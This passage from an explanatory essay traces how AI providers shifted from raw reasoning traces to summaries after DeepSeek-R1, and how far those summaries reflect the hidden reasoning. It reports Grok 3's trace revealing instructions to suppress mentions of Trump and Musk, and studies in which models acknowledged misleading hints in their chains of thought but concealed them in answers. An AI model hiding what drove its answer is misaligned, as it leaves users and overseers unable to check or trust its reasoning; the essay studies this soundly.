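These are ordinary reasons to be careful about what customers see, and they still apply when there is little left to keep from competitors. This is weak evidence that summaries do more than protect trade secrets, because OpenAI loses nothing by giving the advice and developers can ignore it.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, however, tells companies that host the gpt-oss models to return the raw trace to developers through their APIs, because a developer's program has to send it back when the model uses tools. OpenAI's notes on the models say that full access to the reasoning makes debugging easier and increases trust in the outputs. Its guidance on raw traces says they are meant for analysis and safety research by the people who implement the models. Developers using OpenAI's hosted models don't need the raw trace for tool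 use, because they can send back the encrypted block instead, but they could benefit from it in the other ways. Even so, the guidance on raw traces said that OpenAI's hosted models would not offer them "for the time being".

Competitive advantage explains this difference, because OpenAI still has something to protect in its hosted models. The reasons it gives for caution with gpt-oss don't account for the difference. Developers already know the private instructions because they wrote them. OpenAI trusts gpt-oss developers to keep harmful passages away from their users, and it could ask the same of its hosted customers. Giving developers a copy of the trace also doesn't train the model on it.

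The comparison is imperfect. Once OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss, it could not withhold the traces, so giving developers access to them was hardly a separate decision. OpenAI's best hosted models are also more capable, and their reasoning might contain more dangerous detail or offer more help to someone planning a jailbreak. These risks are a good reason to withhold some passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7, but a weaker reason to withhold a trace about a greatest common divisor or a bug in a web page from the developer who paid for it. The main reason to withhold traces like those is commercial.

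## How did DeepSeek-R1 change what providers show?

Competition gives companies reasons to hide their models' reasoning, but it can also push them to show more if a rival wins users by showing everything. DeepSeek became such a rival to OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI lengthened its summaries within three weeks, and by the end of February xAI and Anthropic had released models that showed users most or all of the reasoning. In May, Google and Anthropic began replacing raw traces with summaries.

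### Before and after R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and kept its reasoning summaries brief for almost five months. A tester writing in TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* described them as a high-level overview that made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic. According to eWeek, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning.

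DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that displayed its whole chain of thought, on January 20, 2025. The TechTalks tester had already compared o1 and R1 on messy data from the web. o1 handled the data slightly better, but when it failed, the tester got only "a wrong answer and a vague reasoning chain". After one of R1's failures, the trace showed that the software fetching the data was at fault, not the model. The tester still concluded that R1 was the better choice for real applications.

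R1 was also cheaper than o1. The same article lists o1 at $60 per million output tokens and R1 at $2.19 on DeepSeek's own servers. People had several reasons to switch to R1, so its popularity alone doesn't show how much they valued reading its reasoning.

### What OpenAI's executives said

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, eleven days after R1. It gave users of the free version of ChatGPT their first access to OpenAI's reasoning technology, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*. They could now compare it with R1. At launch, o3-mini still came with the short summaries, and TechRadar's senior AI editor criticized it for showing so little compared with DeepSeek.

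OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, answered questions on Reddit the same day. *Sam Altman* (2025), TechCrunch's report on the session, paraphrases Altman as saying that DeepSeek had pushed the company to potentially reveal more of its models' reasoning. This is the most direct link any OpenAI executive drew between R1 and the display of reasoning.

In comments quoted in the report, Weil wrote that OpenAI was working on showing "a bunch more than we show today" and that the change would come very soon. He would not promise the full chain of thought, because "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". But he added that people wanted it, "at least power users", and that OpenAI would look for a balance.

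Altman's better-known remark that day, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", was about releasing models openly, so it is poor evidence about reasoning displays. The TechTalks article opens with this remark, but Altman added that open releases weren't OpenAI's highest priority and that some of his colleagues disagreed with him. His admission that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years is more relevant, since a company with a smaller lead has to worry more about what its rivals' products offer.

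### The o3-mini update of February 6

OpenAI changed the display on February 6, 2025, six days after the Reddit session and 17 days after R1's release. TechCrunch (2025) reported that free and paid ChatGPT users would see the new display with o3-mini, including subscribers who chose its "high reasoning" setting.

Users now got an account of the model's individual steps. *OpenAI’s o3-mini now lets you see the AI’s thought process* (2025) describes OpenAI's demonstration, which used the question "How is today not a Friday?" The steps leading to the answer appeared in a drop-down panel under the time the model had spent thinking.

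The TechTalks tester tried a harder problem, valuing a portfolio that put $140 a month into the "Magnificent 7", a group of large American technology companies. The share prices were in a messy file that also covered other companies. The new summary showed which companies o3-mini counted in the group, which shares it ignored, how it divided the money and how it found each month's opening price. If one of those steps had gone wrong, the tester would have had to guess which one under the old display.

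The raw trace stayed hidden, as OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged in a post that TechCrunch reproduced, though he called the update "a big step closer". He also recalled that when OpenAI briefed people on o1-preview before its release, watching the chain of thought live was usually what convinced them that the model was a big deal. OpenAI therefore knew in 2024 how much a live display impressed people, but still launched o1 with brief summaries.

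In its statement to TechRadar, OpenAI said users had told it that understanding a model's reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. It said the raw chain of thought remained hidden "as it's hard to understand". OpenAI did not mention DeepSeek or distillation in the statement, although Weil had named distillation as the obstacle less than a week earlier.

TechRadar also collected reactions from X, where the longer summary satisfied some people but not others. Mayo Oshin thanked OpenAI but asked for the full chain of thought, and a user called Conor found it "disappointing" that the display was still a summary. Several people accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. TechRadar's editor much preferred the new version, and Roman Pshichenko found the chain of thought "more endearing and funny than the stiff response". Pshichenko was probably praising the summarizer, since OpenAI had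 reworded the text before he saw it. A journalist selected these posts, so they aren't evidence of what most users thought.

### Fuller displays at xAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok 3 on February 17. Users could read most of the model's thoughts, according to Built In's *Elon Musk’s New Grok 3 Model Just Launched, Rivaling Top Models*, but Musk said xAI hid some to prevent distillation. xAI thus showed more than OpenAI and gave the same reason as Weil for not showing everything.

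The display soon embarrassed the company. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that when users asked Grok 3 over the following weekend who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, its chain of thought included a note that it had explicit instructions not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Musk had just promoted Grok 3 as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Users who saw only the answer would have known that the two names were missing, but not why. A summarizer that protected private instructions would also have hidden the reason.

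On February 24, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and showed the model's raw thinking to developers and to customers on its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. None of Anthropic's stated reasons concerned a competitor, but the company may still have been responding to R1. Developing a model takes months, but a company can decide late how much of the model's reasoning to display, as OpenAI had just shown.

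xAI went further in the spring. On April 9, it released a smaller model, Grok 3 Mini, and Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Reasoning Beta*, a page for developers who use the model through Box's service, lists its raw thinking traces as accessible. A copy of xAI's own guide from that period, *Reasoning*, tells developers which field of the response contains the raw trace.

### Google replaces raw thoughts

Google released its first thinking model in December 2024, a month before R1, in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini. It showed the model's raw thoughts until its I/O conference, which opened on May 20, 2025, when it replaced them with summaries.

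Users noticed the change at once. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called it "a fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation, in a post that received 107 likes. Many who replied had used the raw thoughts to find out why a prompt had failed. One had cancelled a Gemini subscription, and another wrote that DeepSeek-R1 was now the more valuable model. A Google employee confirmed that AI Studio would show summaries from then on and asked people how they had been using the raw thoughts, which annoyed some of them further.

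Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller answer in *Massive Regression*. Google had removed raw thoughts from its API months earlier, so API developers were gaining summaries where they had recently had nothing. He argued that summaries made the Gemini app a better product because very few people read the thoughts. He accepted that developers had good uses for raw thoughts and said that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. A product manager for the Gemini API added there that teams sometimes have to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", but didn't list them. The product manager also promised earlier notice of future changes.

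Neither manager mentioned rivals, but one forum user suspected that Google wanted to stop competitors from training on Gemini's traces. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, also described this commercial benefit of hiding traces in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He added the "cynical explanation" that OpenAI may have hidden its models' traces so people wouldn't notice how incoherent they were. He said R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem.

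Google removed the traces from the API first, which fits the suspicion that it wanted to prevent distillation. The API is the easiest place to collect thousands of traces, because a program can send the requests. If Google had mainly been worried about confusing ordinary users, it would have had little reason to start there, since only developers use the API. This evidence is only circumstantial. Kilpatrick said that Google had left raw thoughts in AI Studio because developers needed them there, but didn't say why it had removed them from the API.

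### Anthropic's 5%

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, two days after I/O opened. In its launch announcement, *Claude 4*, Anthropic said a smaller model would now condense long thought processes. This would be needed only "about 5% of the time", because most thought processes were short enough to display in full. Customers who needed raw chains of thought for advanced prompt engineering could contact the sales team about a new "Developer Mode".

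The API documentation published with the models gave a different impression. Willison (2025), in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, quoted a note that the API returns "a summary of Claude's full thinking process" for Claude 4 models, with the stated aim of "preventing misuse". Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also sells access to Claude, states in *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns full thinking output, while Claude 4 models return summarized thinking.

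Both descriptions could be accurate if short traces passed through the system unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published that September, describes such an arrangement, in which users saw the raw thought process up to a certain length and a summary of the rest.

However, the 5% figure is a share of thought processes, and the long ones contain far more text than the short ones. Suppose Claude answers 100 questions, reasoning for 400 tokens on 95 of them and for 20,000 tokens on each of the other five. That makes 38,000 tokens of short reasoning and 100,000 of long reasoning. If Anthropic displayed only the first 1,000 tokens of each long trace as Claude wrote them, users could read 43,000 of the 138,000 original tokens, or about 31%. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic didn't publish the cut-off or the distribution of lengths. But they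 show how a company could summarize only one thought process in 20 and still withhold most of the reasoning. The withheld reasoning would also come from the hardest problems, where users have the most reason to check it.

The figure held, at least roughly, for several months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the first Claude 4 models repeats it, and the Sonnet 4.5 card refers to "a very small minority of cases" without giving a number. The figure no longer describes what users get, because Anthropic's current developer guide states that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought", with no exception for short reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, has summaries that begin with the first token. Anthropic may still make private arrangements like Developer Mode.

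### From summaries to empty fields

In 2026 Anthropic began to leave out the summary too unless a developer requested it. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the first models with this default. Willison (2026) added support for the model and its new display option to his own software on April 16, in *llm-anthropic 0.25*. In May, a Chinese-language version of Anthropic's guide, *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking"), listed two models that omitted the summary by default, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. By late November the English guide listed 14. Developers can still turn summaries on for all of them, so this is a smaller change than the withdrawal of raw traces. But anyone who keeps the default settings now sees none of the reasoning, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking showed nearly all of it.

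xAI also gave up raw traces, but the date is harder to establish. By January 21, 2026, when Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* announced the addition of summaries for a Grok coding model on Oracle's cloud, xAI had moved at least partly to summaries. Developers who reached Grok through a different company could get less. In spring 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, they received a count of reasoning tokens but no reasoning text.

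By June, xAI's *Reasoning* described summaries for Grok 4.3, and the guide for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, said that current Grok models returned only a summary. The November 2026 edition of *Reasoning* describes the same arrangement for Grok 4.7, which also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning with every response in xAI's main API.

The sample summary in xAI's guide, for a physics problem about a projectile launched from a cliff, could easily pass for a raw trace. It restates the question, works through the energy equations line by line and ends by checking the result with "Yes, that makes sense." A reader therefore can't rely on style to tell a summary from the original. xAI used the same sample for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, so it may not be typical of either model's summaries.

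Google's API and OpenAI's hosted models still provide only summaries, not raw thoughts. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a developer was asking where Gemini's summaries had gone, in a post titled *Missing Gemini thought summaries*.

DeepSeek still returns the whole chain of thought through its API, and Mistral does so at high reasoning effort. As with gpt-oss, a company that has published its model's weights would gain little by hiding the chain of thought on its own service.

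### How much did competition matter?

The changes look more like companies arriving at the same practice from different starting points than like a move towards openness followed by a retreat.

| Provider | Early March 2025 | End of May 2025 | Late 2026, through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Detailed summaries in ChatGPT | Detailed summaries in ChatGPT | Summary on request |
| Google | Raw thoughts in AI Studio | Summaries | Summary on request |
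| Anthropic | Raw thinking | Raw if short, partly summarized if long | Summary on request with the newest models |
| xAI | Most of the reasoning | Raw traces from Grok 3 Mini | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace | Raw trace |

There is strong evidence that competition led OpenAI to change its display. Altman named DeepSeek as a reason, if TechCrunch paraphrased him correctly, and the timing supports him. OpenAI had kept its summaries short for almost five months and released o3-mini with them, then replaced them within a week. Brown's recollection strengthens the case, because if OpenAI already knew in 2024 that seeing the reasoning impressed people, then discovering that users liked it can't explain why the company acted in February 2025.

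There are other possible explanations. Weil said on the day of o3-mini's release that the work was already under way, so OpenAI may have started it before R1 became popular. OpenAI had also just given free users their first reasoning model, which was a good reason to improve the display. It credited the change to its users' wishes, but many of those users had just seen R1, and several people in TechRadar's article compared the two directly, so user demand and competition are hard to separate. R1 most likely determined when OpenAI made the change, and perhaps how far it went. It is unknown whether OpenAI would eventually have made it anyway.

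The evidence that R1 influenced the other companies is much weaker. Anthropic showed Claude's raw thinking five weeks after R1 appeared, but it gave its own reasons, and only the timing connects the two. Google showed raw thinking before R1 came out, so R1 can't have caused that. R1 may have encouraged xAI to show most of Grok 3's reasoning, but Musk's recorded comment is only about what xAI held back.

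The pressure that moved OpenAI didn't stop Google and Anthropic from withdrawing raw traces three months later, partly because most users seem to want readable reasoning, and a detailed summary gives them that. OpenAI had been showing only headings and short overviews, so it had something to gain by adding detail. Google and Anthropic had been showing more than a detailed summary and could cut back without disappointing most people. Those who were disappointed were mainly developers and other heavy users. Weil had said that "power users" in particular wanted the full text, and Kilpatrick said that hardly anyone using the Gemini app read the thoughts.

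Those heavy users also had few alternatives. OpenAI already showed only summaries, so customers who left Google or Anthropic over the change would still see only summaries in ChatGPT. DeepSeek showed its model's full reasoning, but TechTalks pointed out that many organizations could not use its service because it runs in China. They could get R1 from American hosts for about $7 to $8 per million tokens, which was far cheaper than o1, but by May R1 was competing with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. VentureBeat described the choice as one between "a top-performing but opaque model" and a more transparent one.

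R1's success also gave companies a stronger reason to hide their traces. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property, and DeepSeek told developers they could distill R1's reasoning. For a company with an expensive model, DeepSeek was a competitor that attracted users by showing its reasoning, and it also showed how quickly a competitor could catch up. A detailed summary was a reasonable response to both problems because it gave users something to read but withheld the exact text that rivals would want for training.

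How much this second concern influenced Google and Anthropic is unclear. Google's managers talked about the experience of using the product. Anthropic talked about length in its announcement and "misuse" in its documentation, which could mean distillation, jailbreaking or both. Length would explain why Anthropic summarized long traces by default, but not why customers had to go through the sales team to read them. If length had been the only problem, Anthropic could have added a setting that any developer could switch on. The sales requirement let Anthropic decide who received raw traces, which would help guard against both distillation and jailbreaking.

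The response to the complaints suggests that the pressure to restore raw traces was weak. OpenAI had changed its display 17 days after R1's release. In May 2025, Kilpatrick told developers that he could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning. A year and a half later, models do far more of their work while reasoning, but Google's API still returns only summaries.

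## Do summaries match the hidden reasoning?

Some users don't realize that the reasoning they are reading is a summary. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, someone wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 appeared to show their full chains of thought, which the poster found "completely legible". A reply pointed out that Anthropic uses a summarizer. An inaccurate summary can be as legible as an accurate one, so the only way to check a summary is to compare it with the hidden reasoning.

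### Coverage and support

A summary's fidelity depends on its completeness and accuracy. Evaluators can measure both by splitting the reasoning trace and the summary into separate claims. Coverage measures completeness as the share of the trace's claims that appear in the summary. Support measures accuracy as the share of the summary's claims that appear in the trace.

coverage = trace claims that appear in the summary ÷ all trace claims

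support = summary claims that the trace contains ÷ all summary claims

In an invented example, a homeowner asks whether to repair a broken boiler for £600 or buy a new one for £2,400, and mentions a gas bill of £1,500 a year. The model's trace makes 20 claims:

1. The repair costs £600.
2. A new boiler costs £2,400.
3. The gas bill is £1,500 a year.
4. The age of the old boiler is unknown.
5. One option is to compare monthly payments.
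6. Over two years, the new boiler would cost £100 a month.
7. The repair is a single payment, so this comparison doesn't work.
8. It is better to set the extra cost against the yearly saving.
9. The new boiler costs £1,800 more than the repair.
10. New boilers use about 20% less gas.
11. The 20% is from memory and may be too high.
12. The true figure could be 10%.
13. At 20%, the saving is £300 a year.
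14. At that rate, the new boiler recovers its extra cost in six years.
15. At 10%, the saving is £150 a year.
16. At that rate, recovery takes 12 years.
17. The user hasn't said how long they will stay in the house.
18. Ten years is a reasonable assumption.
19. Six years is less than ten.
20. The user should replace the boiler.

The summarizer turns this into six claims:

> I compared the £600 repair with the £2,400 replacement, a difference of £1,800. If a new boiler uses 20% less gas, it saves £300 a year and recovers its extra cost in six years. The user should replace the boiler.

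These are claims 1, 2, 9, 13, 14 and 20. Coverage is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, and support is 6 ÷ 6, or 100%.

The summary has a perfect support score, but the homeowner could easily make a bad decision based on it. It leaves out the doubt in the hidden reasoning about the 20% figure. At 10%, the new boiler would take 12 years to recover its extra cost, longer than the ten years assumed in the reasoning, and the repair would be the better choice. The summary also omits the ten-year assumption, a decisive step that the homeowner could have corrected by mentioning a plan to move in four years. The abandoned comparison of monthly payments is missing too, which might matter to someone who meant to pay in instalments. These omissions don't lower the support score because it covers only what is in the summary.

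The omissions do lower coverage, but coverage treats every claim as equally important. A different summary could make six other choices:

> A new boiler costs £1,800 more than the repair. If it uses 20% less gas, it recovers the extra cost in six years. The 20% is from memory, though, and at 10% it would take 12 years. Assuming a stay of ten years, the user should replace the boiler.

| | First summary | Second summary |
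|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 30% |
| Support | 100% | 100% |
| Includes the doubt about the 20% | No | Yes |
| Includes the ten-year assumption | No | Yes |

The second summary is far more useful than the first, but both get the same scores. A good test of fidelity would therefore also identify the decisive claims in each trace and count how many appear in the summary.

Both measures depend on judgement. If the first summary had stated that a new boiler saves £300 a year, a lenient judge would count that as supported, since the £300 is in the trace. A strict judge would not, because the trace gives the figure only as an uncertain estimate, and support would fall to 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Coverage also depends on how the judge divides the text into claims. Treating claims 5 to 7 as a single claim would leave 18 claims in the trace and raise coverage to 33%. Coverage figures from two studies are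 comparable only if both split the traces in the same way.

### What providers have promised and tested

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the company's summaries "quite faithful", which could refer to coverage, support or both. Anthropic says summarizing "preserves the key ideas", which refers to coverage of the important claims. Whether the first boiler summary meets that standard depends on whether the model's doubt counts as a key idea.

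Some omissions are deliberate. When discussing o3-mini with eWeek, OpenAI said it removes "unsafe" content from its summaries. It also simplifies the reasoning in the same step, which can leave the summary with claims the reasoning doesn't fully support if the simpler version is more definite than the original.

The *o1 System Card* reports two tests of OpenAI's summarizer. In the first, OpenAI gave o1-preview the prompts from its standard refusal evaluation, which checks whether a model complies with harmful requests. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. In the second, OpenAI used prompts from its tests for reciting training data and found no improper recitation in the summaries. The full o1 launched with the same summarizer, so OpenAI relied on these earlier results.

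This safety test compares the summary with the answer instead of the trace. Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and the model recalls a method in its trace before deciding to refuse. A summary that included the method would match the trace but fail the test, while one that mentioned only the refusal would pass. A summary would also pass if it described harmless reasoning the model never followed, and a summarizer could get a perfect score by writing "I thought carefully about this request" every time.

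OpenAI says that in the cases it found, the summarizer "introduced additional harmful content". This content was missing from the answer, but the test can't show whether the summarizer made it up or copied it from the hidden reasoning. The summary would be unfaithful only if the summarizer made it up.

The second result is from the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The summarizer for both models scored 0.95 on the "not_unsafe" measure in the standard refusal evaluation, which means that an automated grader judged about 5% of the summaries to break OpenAI's policies.

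The earlier 0.06% figure excluded cases in which the answer was also unsafe, but that doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. o3's answers scored at least 0.98 in every category of the same evaluation, so no more than about 2% were unsafe. If the summarizer's score was about the same for each model, roughly 3% of o3's responses would have combined an unsafe summary with a safe answer, even if every unsafe answer came with an unsafe summary.

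The safety score may have fallen because the summarizer became less careful, or because OpenAI changed its prompts or its grader. The summaries may also have become more informative. OpenAI introduced longer summaries in February 2025, two months before this system card, and a summary that reports more of the trace has more chances to repeat something disallowed. A provider that worked only on the safety score could improve it by making its summaries vaguer.

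No provider appears to have published figures for coverage or support, although each has the hidden reasoning and the summaries needed to calculate them. Researchers already use automatic measures, such as AlignScore and SummaC, to estimate whether a source text supports an ordinary summary. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) uses such measures on summaries of how-to articles, scientific papers and tables.

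A provider would have to adapt such measures for reasoning traces, because a trace includes statements that the model later rejects, whereas everything in an encyclopedia article is normally meant to be true. The trace for the snail puzzle contains "day 10", so a summary that gave day 10 as the answer might pass a measure based only on matching statements.

The same study also found that when GPT-5 reasoned more before summarizing, its summaries became less faithful to their sources and no better in quality. Larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help Gemini 2.5 Flash either. The results may differ for reasoning traces, but a provider would need to test whether extra reasoning makes its summaries more accurate.

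### How much shorter are the summaries?

Outsiders can measure the length of hidden reasoning more easily than they can check how faithfully a summary reflects it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured this length for GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, a study of what rivals can learn from summaries. They gave the model maths, science, programming and logic problems from a public collection, then calculated the length of each trace by subtracting the visible output from the total that OpenAI reports for billing.

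Among non-empty summaries, the median length was about 592 tokens and the median compression ratio was about 4.2. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 2,500 tokens for a typical trace. Leaving out empty summaries is reasonable because they have no compression ratio, but they also cover none of the reasoning, so excluding them makes the summaries look somewhat more informative than they were across all requests.

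Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Claude's reasoning traces were about five times as long as their summaries on programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. The two ratios are close, but they come from different companies' models and different mixes of problems, so they don't establish a typical figure for the industry.

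A ratio of 4 or 5 doesn't mean the summary has lost three-quarters or more of the content. If a model checks the same sum three times, for example, a summarizer could shorten the trace a great deal without dropping any claims. Equally short summaries can also leave out very different things, as the two boiler summaries show.

A summary's style is no guide to how much is missing either. Zhang and colleagues wanted summaries that resembled OpenAI's, so they wrote instructions for a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had it summarize traces from DeepSeek-R1. The results were very similar in form:

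| | GPT-5.4 mini's own summaries | Imitations made from R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 592 | 537 |
| With bold headings | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| In the first person | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| With mathematical typesetting | 71.9% | 79.1% |

R1's traces were much longer, however, averaging about 6,130 tokens. Dividing that average by the median length of the imitations gives a crude compression ratio of about 11, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. A reader who saw one summary of each kind could not tell that one replaced more than twice as much reasoning as the other.

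Much of a summary can also be about things other than the solution. Zhang and colleagues print one that GPT-5.4 mini returned for a problem about two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), which asked for the number k that makes ka + b point in the same or the opposite direction as a − 3b. The final answer correctly derives k = −1/3 by setting the components of the two combinations, (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), in proportion.

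The summary contains none of this. It lists four planned steps: computing the first combination, computing the second, setting up the proportion and solving the equations. The rest is about presentation, including "I want to make sure each step is clear and makes sense". The summary shows no calculations, so a user who suspected an arithmetic error could not use it to check.

The summary also garbles the first step, describing the model as computing "k as a + b". In the problem, k is the unknown, and the expression is k times a, plus b. The summarizer may have introduced the mistake, or the model may have written something equally loose in its trace. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the trace, so they could not have scored this summary for coverage or support.

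### Comparisons with recovered traces

Panfilov and colleagues compared 18 reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the summaries the providers returned. The problems came from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used AI models to look for possible discrepancies, then inspected every pair themselves.

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. In 8 of those 9 cases, the summary also gave the answer first, so readers could see the order without the trace.

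The ninth case is a geometry problem about two circles and a rectangle. The trace opens with "The answer is 293" and continues with "Let me verify by computing". The summary still opens with the answer, but it continues with "Let me set up coordinates". Both then go through the same calculation, so the summary omits only the remark that the calculation is a check.

This summary would score very well on both measures. It includes nearly every step, and the trace supports what it includes. The missing phrase still matters, because without it a reader could think the answer came from the calculation. The researchers describe the difference as small, and a careful reader might wonder why a derivation begins with its own result.

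A second Opus summary has a clearer fault because it presents a guess as an established result. The problem is to find the area of a triangular region. Early in the trace, the model writes a half-remembered area of 225√3/2 with a question mark, then decides to "compute properly". It calculates the correct area, 507√3. The summary gives the remembered area without the question mark and the calculated one two sentences later. An attentive reader would notice the two different areas but couldn't tell that the first was a guess.

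Read strictly, the trace does not support the summary's claim, but a lenient reader would miss this because the number does appear in the trace. The summarizer also dropped the model's doubt in the boiler example, but there it left out the sentence that expressed the doubt, whereas here it kept the doubtful statement and presented it without the doubt.

The same summary opens by describing the work as "verifying the answer", so it kept the kind of cue that the summary of the circles problem lost. With one example of each, it is hard to tell whether Claude's summarizer tends to remove such cues or does so only occasionally.

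The most serious failure was in a summary from GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem asks for a probability involving twelve letters grouped into six pairs. In the trace, the model counts 1,920 favourable groupings out of 10,395, reduces the fraction to 128/693 and adds the numerator and denominator to get 821. It then writes a few notes on how to set out its reply. The summary, under the heading "Formulating steps", covers only those notes and contains no mathematics.

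Coverage of the solution is therefore zero, as a user would learn that the answer was meant to be clear but not how the model reached 821. Support looks doubtful too. Near the end of the trace, the model considers how to interpret the problem's reference to listing the words alphabetically. In the summary, this seems to have become a plan to list two-letter words for the user. The summary also calls the user's request for a step-by-step approach "a great way to clarify things", where the trace has only "Need step by step".

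Panfilov and colleagues consider these faults consistent with a weaker model summarizing the work of a stronger one. That is a reasonable explanation for the lost question mark, since Opus's trace is terse and the guess is easy to misread. It is less convincing for the summary of formatting notes, because even a weak model's summary should reflect that most of the trace is mathematics. OpenAI's system might instead have returned a summary of only the last part of the trace. Developers have reported summaries missing entirely, and this could be a partial version of the same problem.

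The sample is too small and too selective to give an error rate. The researchers took one response to each of the competition's 30 problems and kept only those whose recovered trace length was within 5% of the provider's reported token count. This filter removed 12 Opus traces and 15 Sol traces. If longer traces failed it more often, the remaining ones would be easier to summarize than average.

The choice of competition probably also affected the results. The problems and answers had been online since 2025, so a model released in 2026 could have seen them in training. Opus would be less likely to begin with the answer if the problem were unpublished, so the figure of 9 in 18 shouldn't be applied to its reasoning in general.

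The traces are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had no original text to check them against, and a matching length can't confirm every word. This hardly affects the Sol example, where the summary leaves out a whole solution, but it matters more for the circles problem, where the finding depends on a single phrase.

In the comparison, summarizers for two leading models left out a doubt and, in one case, an entire solution. The comparison doesn't establish how often this happens, because the researchers describe examples instead of counting all the faults in the 33 pairs. The eight unremarkable cases suggest that Claude's summaries can preserve a feature of the reasoning that a provider might have preferred to hide.

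### What open-weight models can show

Anyone can run an open-weight model and save its chain of thought, which removes uncertainty about what the trace contains. They can then have a second model summarize the trace and compare the two texts. Such direct checks are still rare.

*R3* (2025) includes a small test of how well shortened reasoning matches the original. The project trains models to grade other models' answers and needed concise examples of reasoning as training data. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its own traces by removing "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops" while keeping the tone, style and order of the original. Five annotators then rated a sample of 84 shortened traces, which scored an average of 2.8 out of 3 for faithfulness to the original and 2.7 for consistency of style.

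That is a good result, but the average includes some poor summaries. The paper gives the faithfulness score as 2.8 ± 0.5. If the 0.5 is the standard deviation of the individual ratings, at least a few summaries must have scored below 2, because ratings between 2 and 3 that average 2.8 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.4.

The score may also be higher than a commercial summary would get. R1 was summarizing its own reasoning, whereas a provider's summarizer may be less capable than the model that wrote the trace. R1 was instructed to shorten the trace and keep its style, not to write a brief account for a customer. It was also instructed to cut thinking loops, where a model tends to express doubts or abandon an approach. An annotator who considered such a loop unnecessary might give full marks to a summary that left it out.

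Other researchers have produced pairs of traces and summaries for different purposes. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) used a model to summarize R1's traces in fewer than 100 words, "highlighting key events and outcomes", and compared the lengths of the traces and summaries. A fixed limit compresses the longest traces most, so scoring these pairs for coverage might well show the greatest losses on the hardest problems.

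Two studies of open-weight models suggest how to test for a decisive claim. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its visible answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers.

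These figures describe answers, which the reasoning model writes itself, not summaries. But the method would also suit summaries, because the researcher knows in advance which claim matters and can search for it in both the trace and the summary. Someone could give the same gpt-oss traces to a summarizer and count how many of the summaries mention the hint. If 93 traces out of 100 mentioned it and 62 of their summaries did too, coverage of the hint would be 62 ÷ 93, or about 67%. For a reader who needs to know about the hint, that number would be more useful than coverage of the whole trace.

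Such a study would measure only the summarizer the researcher chose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't released theirs, and a different model with different instructions could do much better or much worse on the same traces. OpenAI could fill part of this gap, without revealing how its hosted models reason, by running its commercial summarizer on traces from gpt-oss and publishing the traces with their summaries.

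## Does an accurate summary show why the model answered as it did?

Even a complete and accurate summary may fail to explain an answer, because the trace it summarizes may omit something that influenced the model. How often this happens depends on the trace's faithfulness, which researchers have tested mainly by planting an influence in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### Anthropic's hint experiment

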